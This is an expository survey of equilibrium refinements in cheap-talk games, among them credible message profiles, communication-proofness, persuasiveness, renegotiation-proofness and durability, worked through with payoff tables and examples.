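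The central idea is a credible message profile, a collection of statements about types. Peeters and Potters (1999), in *Sender-Receiver Games*, describe its requirements roughly as follows. The statements name separate groups of types, and the named types tell the truth. If the receiver believes a statement, the resulting action must be best for every type it names. Types that no statement names may say whatever suits them, because what they say does not change the receiver's best reply.

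One of Rabin's examples, with two equally likely types, shows how the last requirement works.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type t₁ | 10, 10 | 0, 4 | 8, 0 |
| Type t₂ | 6, 0 | 8, 0 | 0, 4 |

A receiver who believes "my type is t₁" chooses a₁, which is the best action for t₁. Type t₂ may make the same claim, since it gets 6 if the receiver believes it and 0 if the receiver finds out the truth. The receiver can still safely act on the claim, because even if both types always make it, a₁ yields the receiver 5 on average and the other actions yield 2. As Peeters and Potters remark, a receiver who maximises expected payoff cares whether accepting a message is worthwhile, not whether the message is true.

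Because the theory requires a credible message to bring the sender's best possible action, it predicts the outcome of only some games. In Game 1, both types get their best action, L, if the receiver believes their refusal to answer, so both will refuse, and this conclusion does not require assuming an equilibrium. In Game 2, "my type is s" does not qualify, because the receiver answers it with C and type s would rather have L. The statement is safe to believe in the fully revealing equilibrium, but the theory does not require the receiver to believe it.

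Peeters and Potters find this too strict. They would count a statement as credible if it gets the types that send it the best action available from the statements in the profile, and if the receiver does not regret believing it. If several such profiles remain, they choose the one best for the receiver.

Rabin's stricter test has an advantage in the Blume game where no equilibrium survives Farrell's test. That game is the same as another of Rabin's examples, except that 1 is added to each of the sender's payoffs. Rabin does not count the claim "my type is t₁" as credible, because t₂ would make the same claim and the receiver could not safely act on it. He predicts that the receiver will choose a₃ whatever the sender's type.

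### Measuring how strongly types would deviate

When a test rejects every equilibrium, another response is to measure how badly each one fails. *Equilibrium Selection in Cheap Talk Games* (De Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal, 2011) introduced the Average Credible Deviation Criterion for this purpose, which generalises tests such as Farrell's. Under this criterion, an equilibrium is less stable the more often the sender has a credible deviation and the larger that deviation is. The criterion can therefore favour one equilibrium even when all of them have credible deviations.

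The two equilibria at a bias of 0.1 are a natural case to try. The plainest measure that combines frequency and size is the average gain over all types. If a(θ) is the equilibrium action for type θ and a′(θ) is the action it could bring about with a credible neologism, the measure is

G = ∫₀¹ [ u(a′(θ), θ) − u(a(θ), θ) ] dθ

with a gain of zero for types that have no credible neologism. This measure illustrates the idea and should not be taken for the exact index that de Groot Ruiz and colleagues use, which may weight or scale the gains differently.

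Under babbling, a type below 0.2 can bring about the action 0.1 instead of 0.5. Its loss falls from (0.4 − θ)² to θ², so it gains 0.16 − 0.8θ. This gain falls linearly from 0.16 at θ = 0 to zero at θ = 0.2, so it averages 0.08. A fifth of all types are in this group, so the group contributes 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 to G. The same calculation applies to the other three neologisms, since each gain is also linear between zero and its peak.

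| Equilibrium | Credible neologism | Share of types | Largest gain | Contribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | below 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.016 |
| Babbling | above 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| Two intervals | 0.075 to 0.325 | 0.250 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Two intervals | above 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.122 | 0.022 |

G is about 0.074 in the babbling equilibrium and 0.025 in the two-interval equilibrium. The share of types that could gain is similar (67 and 62 per cent), but the gains are much smaller with two intervals. On this measure the two-interval equilibrium is more stable, which agrees with the usual practice in applied work.

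The Stiglitz critique applies to such a ranking as much as to Farrell's test, because both measure gains in the same way. The ranking's proponents defend it mainly by its predictions. *Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2015) reports that it accounts for the results of several experiments in which behaviour settled into an equilibrium, including cases where other tests make no prediction. A further experiment, *For those about to talk we salute you* (2013), supports treating stability as a matter of degree.

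### Comparing whole equilibria

If a new message changes what the old ones mean, one can require that every message be interpreted as part of some equilibrium, and then compare the equilibria. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) bases a criterion called persuasiveness on this idea.

The test of whether equilibrium E is more persuasive than equilibrium F starts with a message sent in E and the types that send it. At least one of these types must strictly prefer E. If none prefers F, E is more persuasive. If some do prefer F, they are ranked and must switch to E one at a time. When a type's turn comes, the types that prefer E and those ranked above it have already switched, so the receiver attributes the message it sends in F to the types that remain. If each type in turn does at least as well by switching as by staying, E is more persuasive. An equilibrium is most persuasive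 if it is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the sender different payoffs.

Zeng illustrates the unravelling with workers of productivity 1, 2 and 3 who can buy education to impress an employer. In one equilibrium, nobody buys education and everyone earns 2.1. In another, the two abler types buy the same amount, and after paying for it the middle type nets 1.85 and the top type 2.13. The middle type prefers the equilibrium without education. But if the top type starts buying education, the employer infers that a worker without it has low or middle productivity, and pays 1.36. The middle type then does better by buying education too.

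The same step fails in Game 2 when we try to replace full revelation with babbling. Type s prefers babbling, which gives it 50 instead of 20. Type t would have to babble too, but that would give it 10, and it still gets 20 if it keeps saying "my type is t". Replacing babbling with full revelation works because type t can use its message without type s's cooperation. Full revelation is therefore more persuasive than babbling, but not the reverse. In Game 1 both types prefer babbling, so babbling is more persuasive there.

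Zeng also applies the criterion to three games from *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. The receiver has three actions, one suited to each of the two types and one, a(T), suited to the prior. The entries are the sender's payoffs for types t₁ and t₂.

| Action | "I will tell you" | "I won't tell you" | "I can't tell you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(t₁) | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| a(t₂) | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
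| a(T) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |

Full revelation is the most persuasive outcome in the first game and babbling in the second, and Farrell's test gives the same results. The two tests disagree on the third game, where babbling is the only equilibrium outcome. Farrell's test rejects it because t₁ would gain from naming itself and t₂ would not gain from copying that claim. Zeng objects, in line with the Stiglitz critique, that t₂ would copy the claim to get 1 instead of 0. Persuasiveness accepts babbling, but only because there is no other outcome to compare it with.

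The criterion can also rank equilibria in a cycle. Zeng discusses a signalling game with the payoffs of the three competing pairs above, in which each pair's arrangement is an equilibrium. The arrangement between types 1 and 3 is more persuasive than the one between 1 and 2, which is more persuasive than the one between 2 and 3, which is more persuasive than the one between 1 and 3. All three are more persuasive than the equilibrium in which the types pool and get 2 each. Zeng suggests that the pooling equilibrium may then be the most reasonable prediction, because nobody has to guess which pair will form. That seems sensible in this game, but it means choosing the equilibrium that the criterion ranks last, and Zeng leaves open whether the advice holds more widely.

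### The verdicts on the standard model

The tests differ most when types lie along a scale. The table gives each test's result for the two equilibria at a bias of 0.1 and for the only equilibrium outcome of Blume's game.

| Test | Babbling, b = 0.1 | Two intervals, b = 0.1 | Blume's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neologism-proofness | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Announcement-proofness | rejects | rejects | rejects |
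| Credible message rationalizability | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Average gain from deviating | 0.074 | 0.025 | only candidate |
| Persuasiveness | ranks second | ranks first | only candidate |

The first three results for the standard model don't depend on the bias being 0.1. Chen and colleagues note that whenever the version with evenly spread types and squared losses has more than one equilibrium outcome, announcement-proofness and neologism-proofness each eliminate all of them, and Rabin's concept eliminates none.

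Rabin's concept has so little effect here because no claim meets his requirements. A receiver who believes a claim chooses the average of the types it names, and that action can be ideal for at most one of them. Naming a single type doesn't help, because the receiver then chooses θ and the sender wants θ + b. The only exception is type 1, since the receiver would never choose an action above 1. But with a bias of 0.1, every type from 0.9 upwards also wants the action 1 and would make the same claim. The receiver therefore never has to believe a claim, so the concept rules out neither equilibrium.

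Persuasiveness favours the two-interval equilibrium over babbling if each equilibrium uses no more messages than it needs. Types above 0.475 prefer the upper message's action of 0.65 to the babbling action of 0.5, while types between 0.3 and 0.475 prefer 0.5. But once the types above them switch to the upper message, the receiver no longer answers the babbling message with 0.5. If all types above 0.4 have switched, a sender of type 0.4 who keeps the babbling message shares it with types from 0 to 0.4 and gets 0.2. That sender's ideal action is 0.5, so it prefers 0.65 to 0.2. The same reasoning applies to every type down to 0.3. A move from two intervals to babbling stalls because the highest types never want to follow the middle types. Zeng reports that persuasiveness cannot uniquely select the most informative equilibrium in the model as a whole. The NITS condition, which concerns only the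 lowest type, can do so under a regularity condition.

Which test to use depends on what one wants to know. Rabin's concept suits a cautious receiver who wants to know which statements are safe to act on without relying on any particular equilibrium. However, it often yields no recommendation, and Farrell and Rabin describe the experimental support for its restrictions as mixed. A measure of deviations suits someone who has to predict behaviour in a game where every equilibrium has some flaw. Announcements are better than single neologisms when types would gain by separating from each other, provided the receiver can follow a speech about what other types would have said.

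Persuasiveness withstands the Stiglitz critique better than the other tests, but it is a poor guide to the effect of adding a message. In the version of Game 1 where the sender cannot refuse to answer, both types still prefer babbling and can bring it about by always sending the same message, so persuasiveness already selects babbling. Adding the option to refuse does not alter that selection, although it changes whether full revelation passes Farrell's test.

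## Testing an equilibrium with another round of talk

In all the tests so far, the sender upsets an equilibrium by saying something other than what it prescribes. The sender could also send the prescribed message and then, once the receiver has updated their belief about the sender's type, speak again before the receiver acts. Blume and Sobel (1995) proposed a test for this case in *Communication-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games*. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if new opportunities to communicate would not affect it.

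Their test compares agreements. An agreement is a belief about the sender's type together with an equilibrium of the game that starts from that belief. The equilibrium under test starts from the prior. Each message in it leads the receiver to a new belief, and the players could then adopt any agreement that starts there. Shirataki and Ishikawa (2006), in *Suggestive Dominant Strategies in Cheap-Talk Games*, restate the condition for one agreement to displace another:

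1. Pick a message m that some type sends under the old agreement.
2. Use Bayes's rule to find the receiver's belief after m. If p(t) is the old probability of type t, and σ(m|t) is the probability that type t sends m, the new probability is p′(t) = p(t)σ(m|t) / Σₛ p(s)σ(m|s).
3. Find an equilibrium of the game that starts from p′.
4. Check that every type that sends m gets strictly more from this equilibrium than from the old agreement. If so, the new agreement displaces the old one at m.

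The condition concerns only the sender's payoff, because the receiver cannot lose by listening further. The receiver can ignore the second message and take the action planned after the first, so in any equilibrium of the second round, the receiver expects at least the payoff from that action.

### A game of common interest

Suppose that the sender's type is A or B with equal probability and the receiver chooses A or B. Both players get 1 if the action matches the type and 0 otherwise. Under babbling, both types send the same message, so the receiver still thinks them equally likely and either action is a best reply. Suppose the receiver then tosses a coin, so that each type expects 1/2. If the sender has another chance to speak before the receiver acts, the players can switch to full revelation, which gives each type 1. Full revelation therefore displaces babbling, and nothing displaces full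 revelation because both types already get the most they can.

The example depends on the coin toss. A receiver who always chooses A is also playing a babbling equilibrium, but type A then gets 1 and cannot gain from more talk. Since step 4 requires a strict gain for every type that sends the message, this equilibrium survives, although type B gets 0 and revealing the truth would leave nobody worse off. The problem disappears if the receiver also has a safe action that gives both players 0.6 whatever the type. Under babbling, the receiver then strictly prefers the safe action, and full revelation raises both types' payoffs from 0.6 to 1.

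Blume and Sobel prove that communication-proof outcomes are efficient in a class of common-interest games. They need some such restriction because common interest alone does not guarantee efficiency under the condition as stated, as the example of the receiver who always chooses A shows.

### The verdicts on Games 1 and 2

Lai and Lim note that both babbling and full revelation are communication-proof in Game 1. Babbling survives because both types get 30, the highest payoff in the game. Full revelation survives because once type s has said "my type is s", the receiver is certain of the type and will choose C whatever the sender adds. Both types would have preferred to refuse to answer, but refusing after they have revealed their type has no effect.

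Farrell's test rejects full revelation in Game 1 because it lets the sender refuse to reveal their type. Blume and Sobel's test, communication-proofness, lets the sender say more only after revealing their type, which is why Lai and Lim find that it gives the same result whether the sender has two messages or three. A new message can therefore threaten a truthful equilibrium that a new round of talk leaves intact.

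The partly revealing equilibrium of Game 1 fails this test. After m′, the message that either type may send, the receiver is indifferent between L and R, so the players could agree that the receiver will choose L. Both types would then get 30, more than either expected before.

In Game 2, both main outcomes survive again. Full revelation leaves nothing for a second round to add. Under babbling, type t gets only 10 and would like to reveal itself. But both types sent the same message, so the condition requires both to gain from a second round, and type s already gets 50, the highest payoff in the game.

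Blume and Sobel's test seems too lenient here because it gives type s a veto. If the players could talk again after babbling, type t could credibly say "my type is t", which is why Farrell's test and Zeng's persuasiveness both reject babbling here.

When types lie on a scale, such vetoes protect every equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, the receiver chooses 0.5 under babbling, which is what type 0.4 wants. That type cannot strictly gain from more talk, so babbling survives. In the two-interval equilibrium, types below 0.3 have nothing useful to add, because an interval can be split in two only if it is longer than four times the bias, or 0.4. Types above 0.3 could split again at 0.45, with the receiver choosing 0.375 or 0.725, but type 0.55 gets its ideal action, 0.65, without the split, so it would lose from it.

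The same reasoning applies to any positive bias in this version of the model. An interval no longer than 4b allows no further communication. In a longer interval, the type that lies b below the midpoint already gets its ideal action. Communication-proofness rejects no equilibrium, whereas Farrell's test rejects all of them whenever the bias is below 1/2.

### Why only stable challengers count

An agreement that displaces another may itself be open to displacement. If the players would abandon the challenger as soon as they had adopted it, it is hard to see why it should count against the original. Blume and Sobel therefore divide all agreements into good and bad ones, so that

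- only bad agreements displace a good agreement, and
- some good agreement displaces every bad agreement.

An equilibrium is communication-proof if it is good when paired with the prior.

The idea comes from the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used them to analyse how coalitions divide a payoff. No member of a stable set dominates another member, and every outcome outside the set is dominated by at least one member. Stable sets do not always exist. If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, including any one of them in the set leads to a contradiction.

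Such a circle cannot arise here. At each step, the receiver either considers the same types possible or rules some out, and every type still considered possible gets strictly more. If a chain of displacements returned to its starting point, those types would have to get more from an agreement than they get from that same agreement. Zeng's criterion, by contrast, can rank equilibria in a cycle because some types may be worse off after a switch. Blume and Sobel prove that exactly one division into good and bad is consistent, and that every game in their finite setting has at least one communication-proof equilibrium.

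A game with three equally likely types shows what the division does. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | a₀ | a₁₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Type 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Type 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Under babbling, the receiver chooses a₀ and every type gets a payoff of 1. In a better equilibrium, types 1 and 2 say "I am 1 or 2" and type 3 says "I am 3". The receiver answers the first message with a₁₂ and the second with a₃. Every type now gets 2, and the receiver's expected payoff rises from 4 to about 5.3.

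This equilibrium displaces babbling, but it doesn't survive further talk. After hearing "I am 1 or 2", the receiver has ruled out type 3. The two remaining types can now say which they are, and each gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2. They couldn't have done this from the start, because type 3 would have claimed to be type 1 and got a payoff of 4.

So the equilibrium that everyone prefers to babbling is bad, and so is every other equilibrium that would give all three types more than babbling. This makes babbling good and therefore communication-proof. This is sensible because if type 3 foresees the second round, it will say "I am 1 or 2" in the first and "I am 1" in the second. The receiver can then no longer simply believe "I am 1 or 2", so the players have no reason to expect the better equilibrium to hold.

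### Objections to the displacement condition

The same game illustrates an objection by Shirataki and Ishikawa. In a stable set, an outsider may dominate a member, but another member then dominates the outsider. In the three-type game, the agreement that dominates the outsider separates types 1 and 2, and it works only if the receiver has already ruled out type 3. It is not an equilibrium of the original game. Babbling thus survives because of an agreement that the players could never start with. Shirataki and Ishikawa call this a partial adoption of the stable-set idea and doubt that the surviving equilibria are really stable.

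A referee of Blume and Sobel's paper proposed a stricter condition for displacement, under which types that do not send m must also have nothing to gain from the new agreement's messages. As Shirataki and Ishikawa explain in *Equilibrium Refinement Problems in Cheap-talk Games* (2006), the receiver might otherwise suspect that one of these types had sent m to take part in the second round.

This condition reverses the result in the three-type game. Type 3 gets 2 in the better equilibrium but could get 4 by claiming to be type 1 in the second round, so separating types 1 and 2 no longer displaces that equilibrium. The better equilibrium is now good and displaces babbling.

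Which version is more convincing depends on whether the conversation can continue. The better equilibrium is safe if the receiver acts immediately after the first message, but if the receiver can ask "which of the two?", type 3 has a reason to lie in the first round. Baliga and Sjöström address that possibility in their work on durability.

Shirataki and Ishikawa also object to how the test treats types that randomise. In their example with four types, type 2 tosses a coin between two messages that each give it a payoff of 1. After one of these messages, the receiver assigns probabilities of 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 to types 1, 2 and 3. A second round would then raise type 2's payoff to 2, so the original equilibrium fails the test. But if type 2 expects the second round, it will always send the message that leads to it. The receiver should then consider the three types equally likely, and with that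 belief the responses that made the second round attractive are no longer best replies.

In place of displacement, they propose *suggestive domination*. For a new agreement to dominate an equilibrium, no type that sends the message may lose, at least one must gain, and types that send it only sometimes or never must have nothing to gain. They prove that every cheap-talk game in their finite setting has an equilibrium that no agreement dominates, so they don't need to divide agreements into good and bad.

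In their example, this selects the equilibrium that Blume and Sobel's test rejects. It also rejects complete babbling there. Babbling passes the original test because type 2 would gain nothing from more talk, even though the other three types would benefit. Allowing some types to break even would also fix the problem in the simple matching game, where type A blocks full revelation although it would lose nothing.

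### When both players have private information

*Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) extends the test to games in which both players have private information and can talk. Two players want to coordinate on L or R. Each has a private type u between 0 and 1, and gets u if both choose R, 1 − u if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. A player prefers L if u is below 1/2 and R if it is above, and the preference is stronger the further u is from 1/2. The players exchange messages, then choose at the same time.

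A new agreement here must be a Pareto improvement, so no type of either player loses and some type strictly gains. Heller and Kuzmics call an equilibrium strongly communication-proof if no agreement displaces it, and weakly communication-proof if no strongly communication-proof agreement displaces it. Blume and Sobel's division into good and bad lies between the two. An agreement that nothing displaces is good, and no good agreement can displace another good one.

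For these coordination games, the choice of version doesn't matter. The main theorem of Heller and Kuzmics shows that both versions select the same equilibria, which have three properties:

- The players always coordinate.
- They choose the outcome that both prefer whenever there is one.
- They reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly.

Suppose types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone always chooses R in the starting equilibrium. The players always coordinate, but two players who both prefer L still end up with R. Type 0.2 gets a payoff of 0.2, and type 0.8 gets 0.8.

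Now let each player first announce L or R. If both say L, they choose L, and otherwise they choose R. Type 0.2 says L. Half the time the other player does too, and type 0.2 gets 0.8. The other half of the time it gets 0.2, as before. Its average payoff is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5.

Type 0.8 says R and still gets 0.8. The same calculation gives every type below 1/2 an expected payoff of 1/2, while every type above 1/2 keeps its original payoff. The average payoff across all types rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

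No player gains by lying. If type 0.8 said L, it would get 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, an average of 0.5 instead of 0.8. If type 0.2 said R, it would get 0.2 for certain. Lying doesn't pay however common each type is, because saying L can only help a player who prefers L and can only hurt one who prefers R. Heller and Kuzmics stress that communication-proof equilibria remain equilibria when players' beliefs about each other change.

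Once the players have announced their sides, no mutually beneficial change is left. If both said L, they are about to get what they both prefer. If they disagreed, moving from R to L would hurt the player who said R. Type 0.8 gains nothing from the move away from "always R", so "always R" would have survived if the test required every type to gain strictly.

The third property follows from the players' incentives. When the players are sure to coordinate, a message matters to the sender only because it affects the probability that they coordinate on R. Every type below 1/2 wants that probability as low as possible, and every type above 1/2 wants it as high as possible. If "I strongly prefer L" made L more likely than "I slightly prefer L" did, every type below 1/2 would claim the strong preference.

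The equilibrium does not always maximize the players' total payoff. Suppose type 0.1 meets type 0.6 and they choose R because they disagree. Their payoffs add up to 0.7, but would have added up to 1.3 at L, since type 0.1 cares much more about the choice. The equilibrium is still interim Pareto efficient, which is the sense of efficiency Heller and Kuzmics use: no other arrangement could make some type better off without making another worse off.

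Communication-proofness rules out waste and miscoordination, but the theorem doesn't determine who gives way when players disagree. They could fall back on L instead of R, or use their messages to carry out a joint coin toss.

### The secret handshake and evolutionary stability

So far, players have used the second round of talk deliberately to look for something better. The test can also be interpreted without any planning. A large population settles into an equilibrium, a few newcomers try something else, and strategies that do better spread.

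In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how talk can help such newcomers, in an argument known as the secret handshake. Suppose everyone in the stag hunt hunts rabbits and gets 7. Newcomers say a word that nobody else uses, then hunt stag if their partner says it too and rabbits otherwise. A newcomer gets 7 with an ordinary partner, like everyone else, and 9 with another newcomer. Newcomers therefore do better on average, and their number grows.

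The handshake is secure in this game because an imitator who says the word but hunts rabbits gets 8 from a stag-hunting partner, less than the 9 from hunting stag. The handshake could also spread in Susan and Roberto's prisoner's dilemma, raising payoffs from 6 to 7. But imitators who give it and then choose low effort would get 8, so they would destroy the cooperation.

The argument also applies to the matching game with a safe action. At first, everyone babbles and gets 0.6. Newcomer senders then use one unused message for type A and another for type B, and newcomer receivers choose the matching action. When a newcomer meets someone from the old population, the receiver still chooses the safe action and both get 0.6. When two newcomers meet, both get 1. Communication therefore displaces babbling, as in Blume and Sobel's test, although the players here never compare agreements.

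Blume's earlier paper, *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity* (1996), reviews the limits of this reasoning. Evolutionary stability requires that a small group of newcomers cannot upset a population's behaviour. It predicts communication in common-interest games, where one outcome is best for both players, but in many games where interests agree only in part, no set of equilibria is stable in this sense.

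Lai and Lim note that evolutionary stability rules out both main outcomes of Game 1. Suppose first that the population plays full revelation and one message is unused. Since nobody sends that message, receivers lose nothing by drifting towards answering it with L. Revelation then breaks down as it did with the symbol "&".

Babbling is no safer. The receiver chooses L whatever the sender says, so senders lose nothing if type s drifts towards one message and type t towards another. Once the messages are informative enough, receivers gain by choosing C and R. (Lai and Lim report the same result for the version with only two messages. Full revelation uses both of them, so the argument from an unused message does not apply there.)

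Blume solves this by looking for a stable set of equilibria. One equilibrium can replace another if the new strategies are best replies both to each other and to the old ones. A player then loses nothing by switching early, whether or not the others follow. A stable set is a smallest closed set of equilibria that contains every equilibrium that can replace one of its members. Blume proves that every finite game has one.

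In games where the players share enough interests, the stable sets contain only equilibria in which the sender reveals something. In Game 1, however, babbling and full revelation can each replace the other through small drifts, so a stable set that contains one must contain both. Blume also considers a looser rule, under which only one of the two players has to be able to switch to the new strategy without lowering their payoff against the old one. This rule rejects babbling in the Crawford–Sobel model when interests are closely aligned, which Blume and Sobel's test cannot do.

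The handshake works only if some messages are unused. Blume assumes a very large set of messages, so that some can always fall out of use and newcomers can use them. If a population used every message at random, newcomers would first have to wait for one to become free. Heller and Kuzmics reach a more definite result for their coordination games, where communication-proof equilibria are also evolutionarily stable.

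### Talking again in a long relationship

Further talk can also weaken truthful communication by making threats less credible. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study a sender who repeatedly advises the same receiver, each time on a new, unrelated problem. After each problem, both players see what the other did, so the receiver can threaten never to listen again after a lie. If both players are patient enough, this threat supports truth-telling even where it is impossible in a single encounter.

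In the standard model with a bias of 0.1, the receiver would like to learn the true type and choose the action equal to it, in which case the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses 0.01 in each period. The threat against lying is a return to babbling, which is worse for both players. But after a lie, both would rather talk things over and start again than carry out the threat. If the sender expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters lying.

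Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require an equilibrium to be weakly renegotiation-proof, a condition that Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin introduced in 1989. The condition rules out any equilibrium in which one continuation is better for both players than another, because the players would abandon the worse one. They prove that the receiver cannot get a payoff close to the best one truthful advice could bring under this condition.

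The reasoning runs roughly as follows. To deter lies, a punishment must lower the sender's payoff. If it lowered the receiver's payoff as well, both would want to call it off. So the receiver must do at least as well during the punishment as before. But if the receiver was already getting almost the highest possible payoff, the punishment must also consist of nearly truthful advice and nearly ideal actions for the receiver. The sender is then hardly worse off than before, so there is no real punishment. (The result does not apply to Games 1 and 2, where honesty is already an equilibrium of a single encounter and needs no threat.)

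The sender can keep giving truthful advice if the receiver shares the benefit with her. With a bias of 0.1, the receiver might respond to a true report of θ with θ + 0.03. The receiver then loses 0.0009 and the sender loses 0.0049, less than half of what she loses when the receiver chooses θ. If she lies, she must still report truthfully for a period, while the receiver uses her reports fully for low types and chooses unusually low actions for high types. This hurts the sender more than the receiver because she prefers higher actions.

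Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that the players can also reach the same compromise if the sender exaggerates every report by 0.03 and the receiver, knowing this, acts as if the report were true. Actions and payoffs are the same, so the possibility of renegotiation limits how the players share the benefits of information but does not determine whether the sender's reports are literally true.

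## When the receiver can keep asking

Under Blume and Sobel's test, a conversation reopens only if every type that sent a message gains from further talk. In practice, the receiver often decides whether to continue, and she can ask for more detail even when some types would rather she didn't. Baliga and Sjöström's test gives her this choice. After each message, she either acts or asks another question, and the sender cannot volunteer further messages.

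The receiver learns nothing from her own decision to ask, so on Tuesday she still believes Monday's message. If the sender said "I am a or b" on Monday and says "I am c" on Tuesday, one of the statements must be false, and she disregards the later one.

The receiver's questions can split a group of types that share a message in equilibrium, which may destroy the equilibrium. They can also split the group that a neologism names, and then the neologism no longer counts as an objection. An equilibrium is called durable if it withstands her questions and every objection that also withstands them.

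### The recursion

Whether a group would split under questioning depends on whether the smaller groups inside it would split, so Baliga and Sjöström start with single types and work up to larger groups.

1. A credible neologism that names one type is durable, because the receiver has nothing left to ask.
2. For a credible neologism that names a larger group K, suppose that the receiver believes it and is about to choose B(K), her best action for that group. Look for a smaller group S inside K whose types all strictly prefer B(S) to B(K), while the other types in K do not.
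3. If such an S exists and "my type is in S" is itself durable, the receiver can get more information by asking, so the neologism that names K is not durable. Otherwise it is.

Each step of the calculation refers only to smaller groups, so the calculation ends if there are finitely many types. An equilibrium is durable neologism-proof if no credible and durable neologism upsets the equilibrium as a whole and none exists inside any group of types that share an equilibrium message.

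The idea resembles coalition-proof equilibrium in games with complete information, except that the coalitions here consist of types rather than players. Under coalition-proofness, a coalition's plan to deviate counts against an equilibrium only if no part of the coalition would then abandon the plan.

### A receiver who loses by asking

One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples has three equally likely types. The sender's payoff comes first.

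| Action | Type a | Type b | Type c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 3, −3 |
| C | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| D | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | −1, −1 |

If the receiver hears only one message, types a and b can say "I am a or b" while type c says "I am c". She answers D to the first message and C to the second. Types a and b get 2 each and type c gets 1, and none gains by sending the other message. The receiver gets 4 from types a and b and 3 from type c, an average of 3.67. This equilibrium passes Farrell's test because, although types a and b would each like to identify themselves and get 4, type c would make the same claim to get 3 instead of 1.

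Now suppose the receiver, having ruled out type c, can follow up with "which one, a or b?" Type a gets 4 by naming itself and only 2 if she chooses D, while type b would get 0 by calling itself a. "I am a" is therefore credible within the group, and it is durable because it names a single type. The equilibrium fails because the receiver can tell a from b.

If type c foresees the question, it will say "I am a or b" on Monday and either "I am a" or "I am b" on Tuesday. Suppose it makes each Tuesday claim half the time. After "I am a", the probability of type a is 2/3 and that of type c is 1/3. Actions A and D would each give the receiver 7/3 on average, and C gives her 3, so she chooses C. Type a then does no better by making the claim than it would by babbling.

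Under babbling, the receiver chooses C and gets 3, and each type gets 1. Farrell's test rejects this equilibrium because the message "I am a or b" would lead the receiver to choose D, which helps a and b and hurts c. But a receiver who believed that message would then ask which of the two she was facing, so the objection isn't durable. No other neologism is credible, and babbling is the only equilibrium outcome that survives.

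Being able to keep asking lowers the receiver's average payoff by 0.67. Types a and b lose 1 each, and type c gets the same as before. The receiver would gain by committing in advance not to separate a from b, but a promise alone would not convince anyone, because once she believed "I am a or b", she would expect 5 from asking again and 4 from acting at once. She would need an arrangement that makes a second question impossible, such as a deadline that falls as soon as the message arrives. Baliga and Sjöström point out that their earlier work with Corchón, on planners who rely on others for information, implicitly assumed such a commitment.

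### Questions that reveal more

Asking can also help the receiver. Another of Baliga and Sjöström's examples has four types. In one equilibrium, types a, b and c send the same message and get a compromise action, while type d identifies itself. In a second equilibrium, every type identifies itself. Farrell's test rejects this full revelation because types a, b and c all prefer the compromise and could say "I am a, b or c, but I won't tell you which", which type d would not want to copy. The first equilibrium passes the test.

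Both results reverse when the receiver can ask further questions. Types a and b would do even better with a different action, which the receiver would choose if she knew she faced one of them. Type c dislikes this action, but type d likes it so much that "I am a or b" would not be credible at the start. Once the receiver has ruled out type d, the claim becomes credible, and a and b then have no reason to say anything more precise. She can therefore always break up the group of three, so the equilibrium that depends on this group fails. The group's objection to full revelation fails too, so full revelation survives.

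(The payoffs in the 2006 draft do not support the receiver's compromise action, because another action would serve her better against a, b and c. The argument holds for any payoffs with the rankings described here.)

Asking again helps only when some type in the group that refused would gain by answering truthfully, so it cannot produce full revelation in Game 1. When the sender says "I won't tell you my type", the receiver chooses L and both types get 30. Either type would get only 20 by answering a second question truthfully, so both refuse again and the refusal is durable.

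The results for Game 2 stay the same too. "My type is t" names a single type, so it is durable and still upsets babbling, while full revelation faces no credible objection. Even with durability required, every equilibrium still fails in some games, because the claim that upsets the only equilibrium outcome of Blume's game also names a single type.

### Objections made in stages

Durability sometimes throws out an objection for the wrong reason. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with a third game, again with equally likely types.

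| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Type b | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Type c | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 2 |

Full revelation is an equilibrium here. Types a and b each get 3 instead of the 1 they get from babbling, c still gets 1, and the receiver's average payoff rises from 2 to 3.33. Babbling is still durable neologism-proof. As in the game that introduced announcements, neither a nor b can credibly name itself alone, because the other would copy the claim. "I am a or b" is credible, since the receiver would answer it with B, but it is not durable, because type a would then name itself to get A. The message therefore doesn't count against babbling because it would lead to more talk, even though a, b and the receiver would all welcome that talk.

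The remedy is to judge a neologism by where the conversation ends. The sender says "I am a or b" on the first day, and the receiver waits because she expects to hear more. A neologism that names the group S is sequentially credible if S can split into final groups such that

- every type in S strictly prefers the action its final group brings about to its equilibrium action,
- no type outside S would gain from any of these actions,
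- no type in S would rather be in another final group, and
- no final group could split again in the same way.

Types a and b meet these conditions by separating on the second day. Each then gets 3 instead of 1 and would get only 2 by posing as the other, and type c has no reason to copy either of them. An equilibrium is sequential neologism-proof if no sequentially credible neologism upsets it, so the babbling equilibrium is not sequential neologism-proof here.

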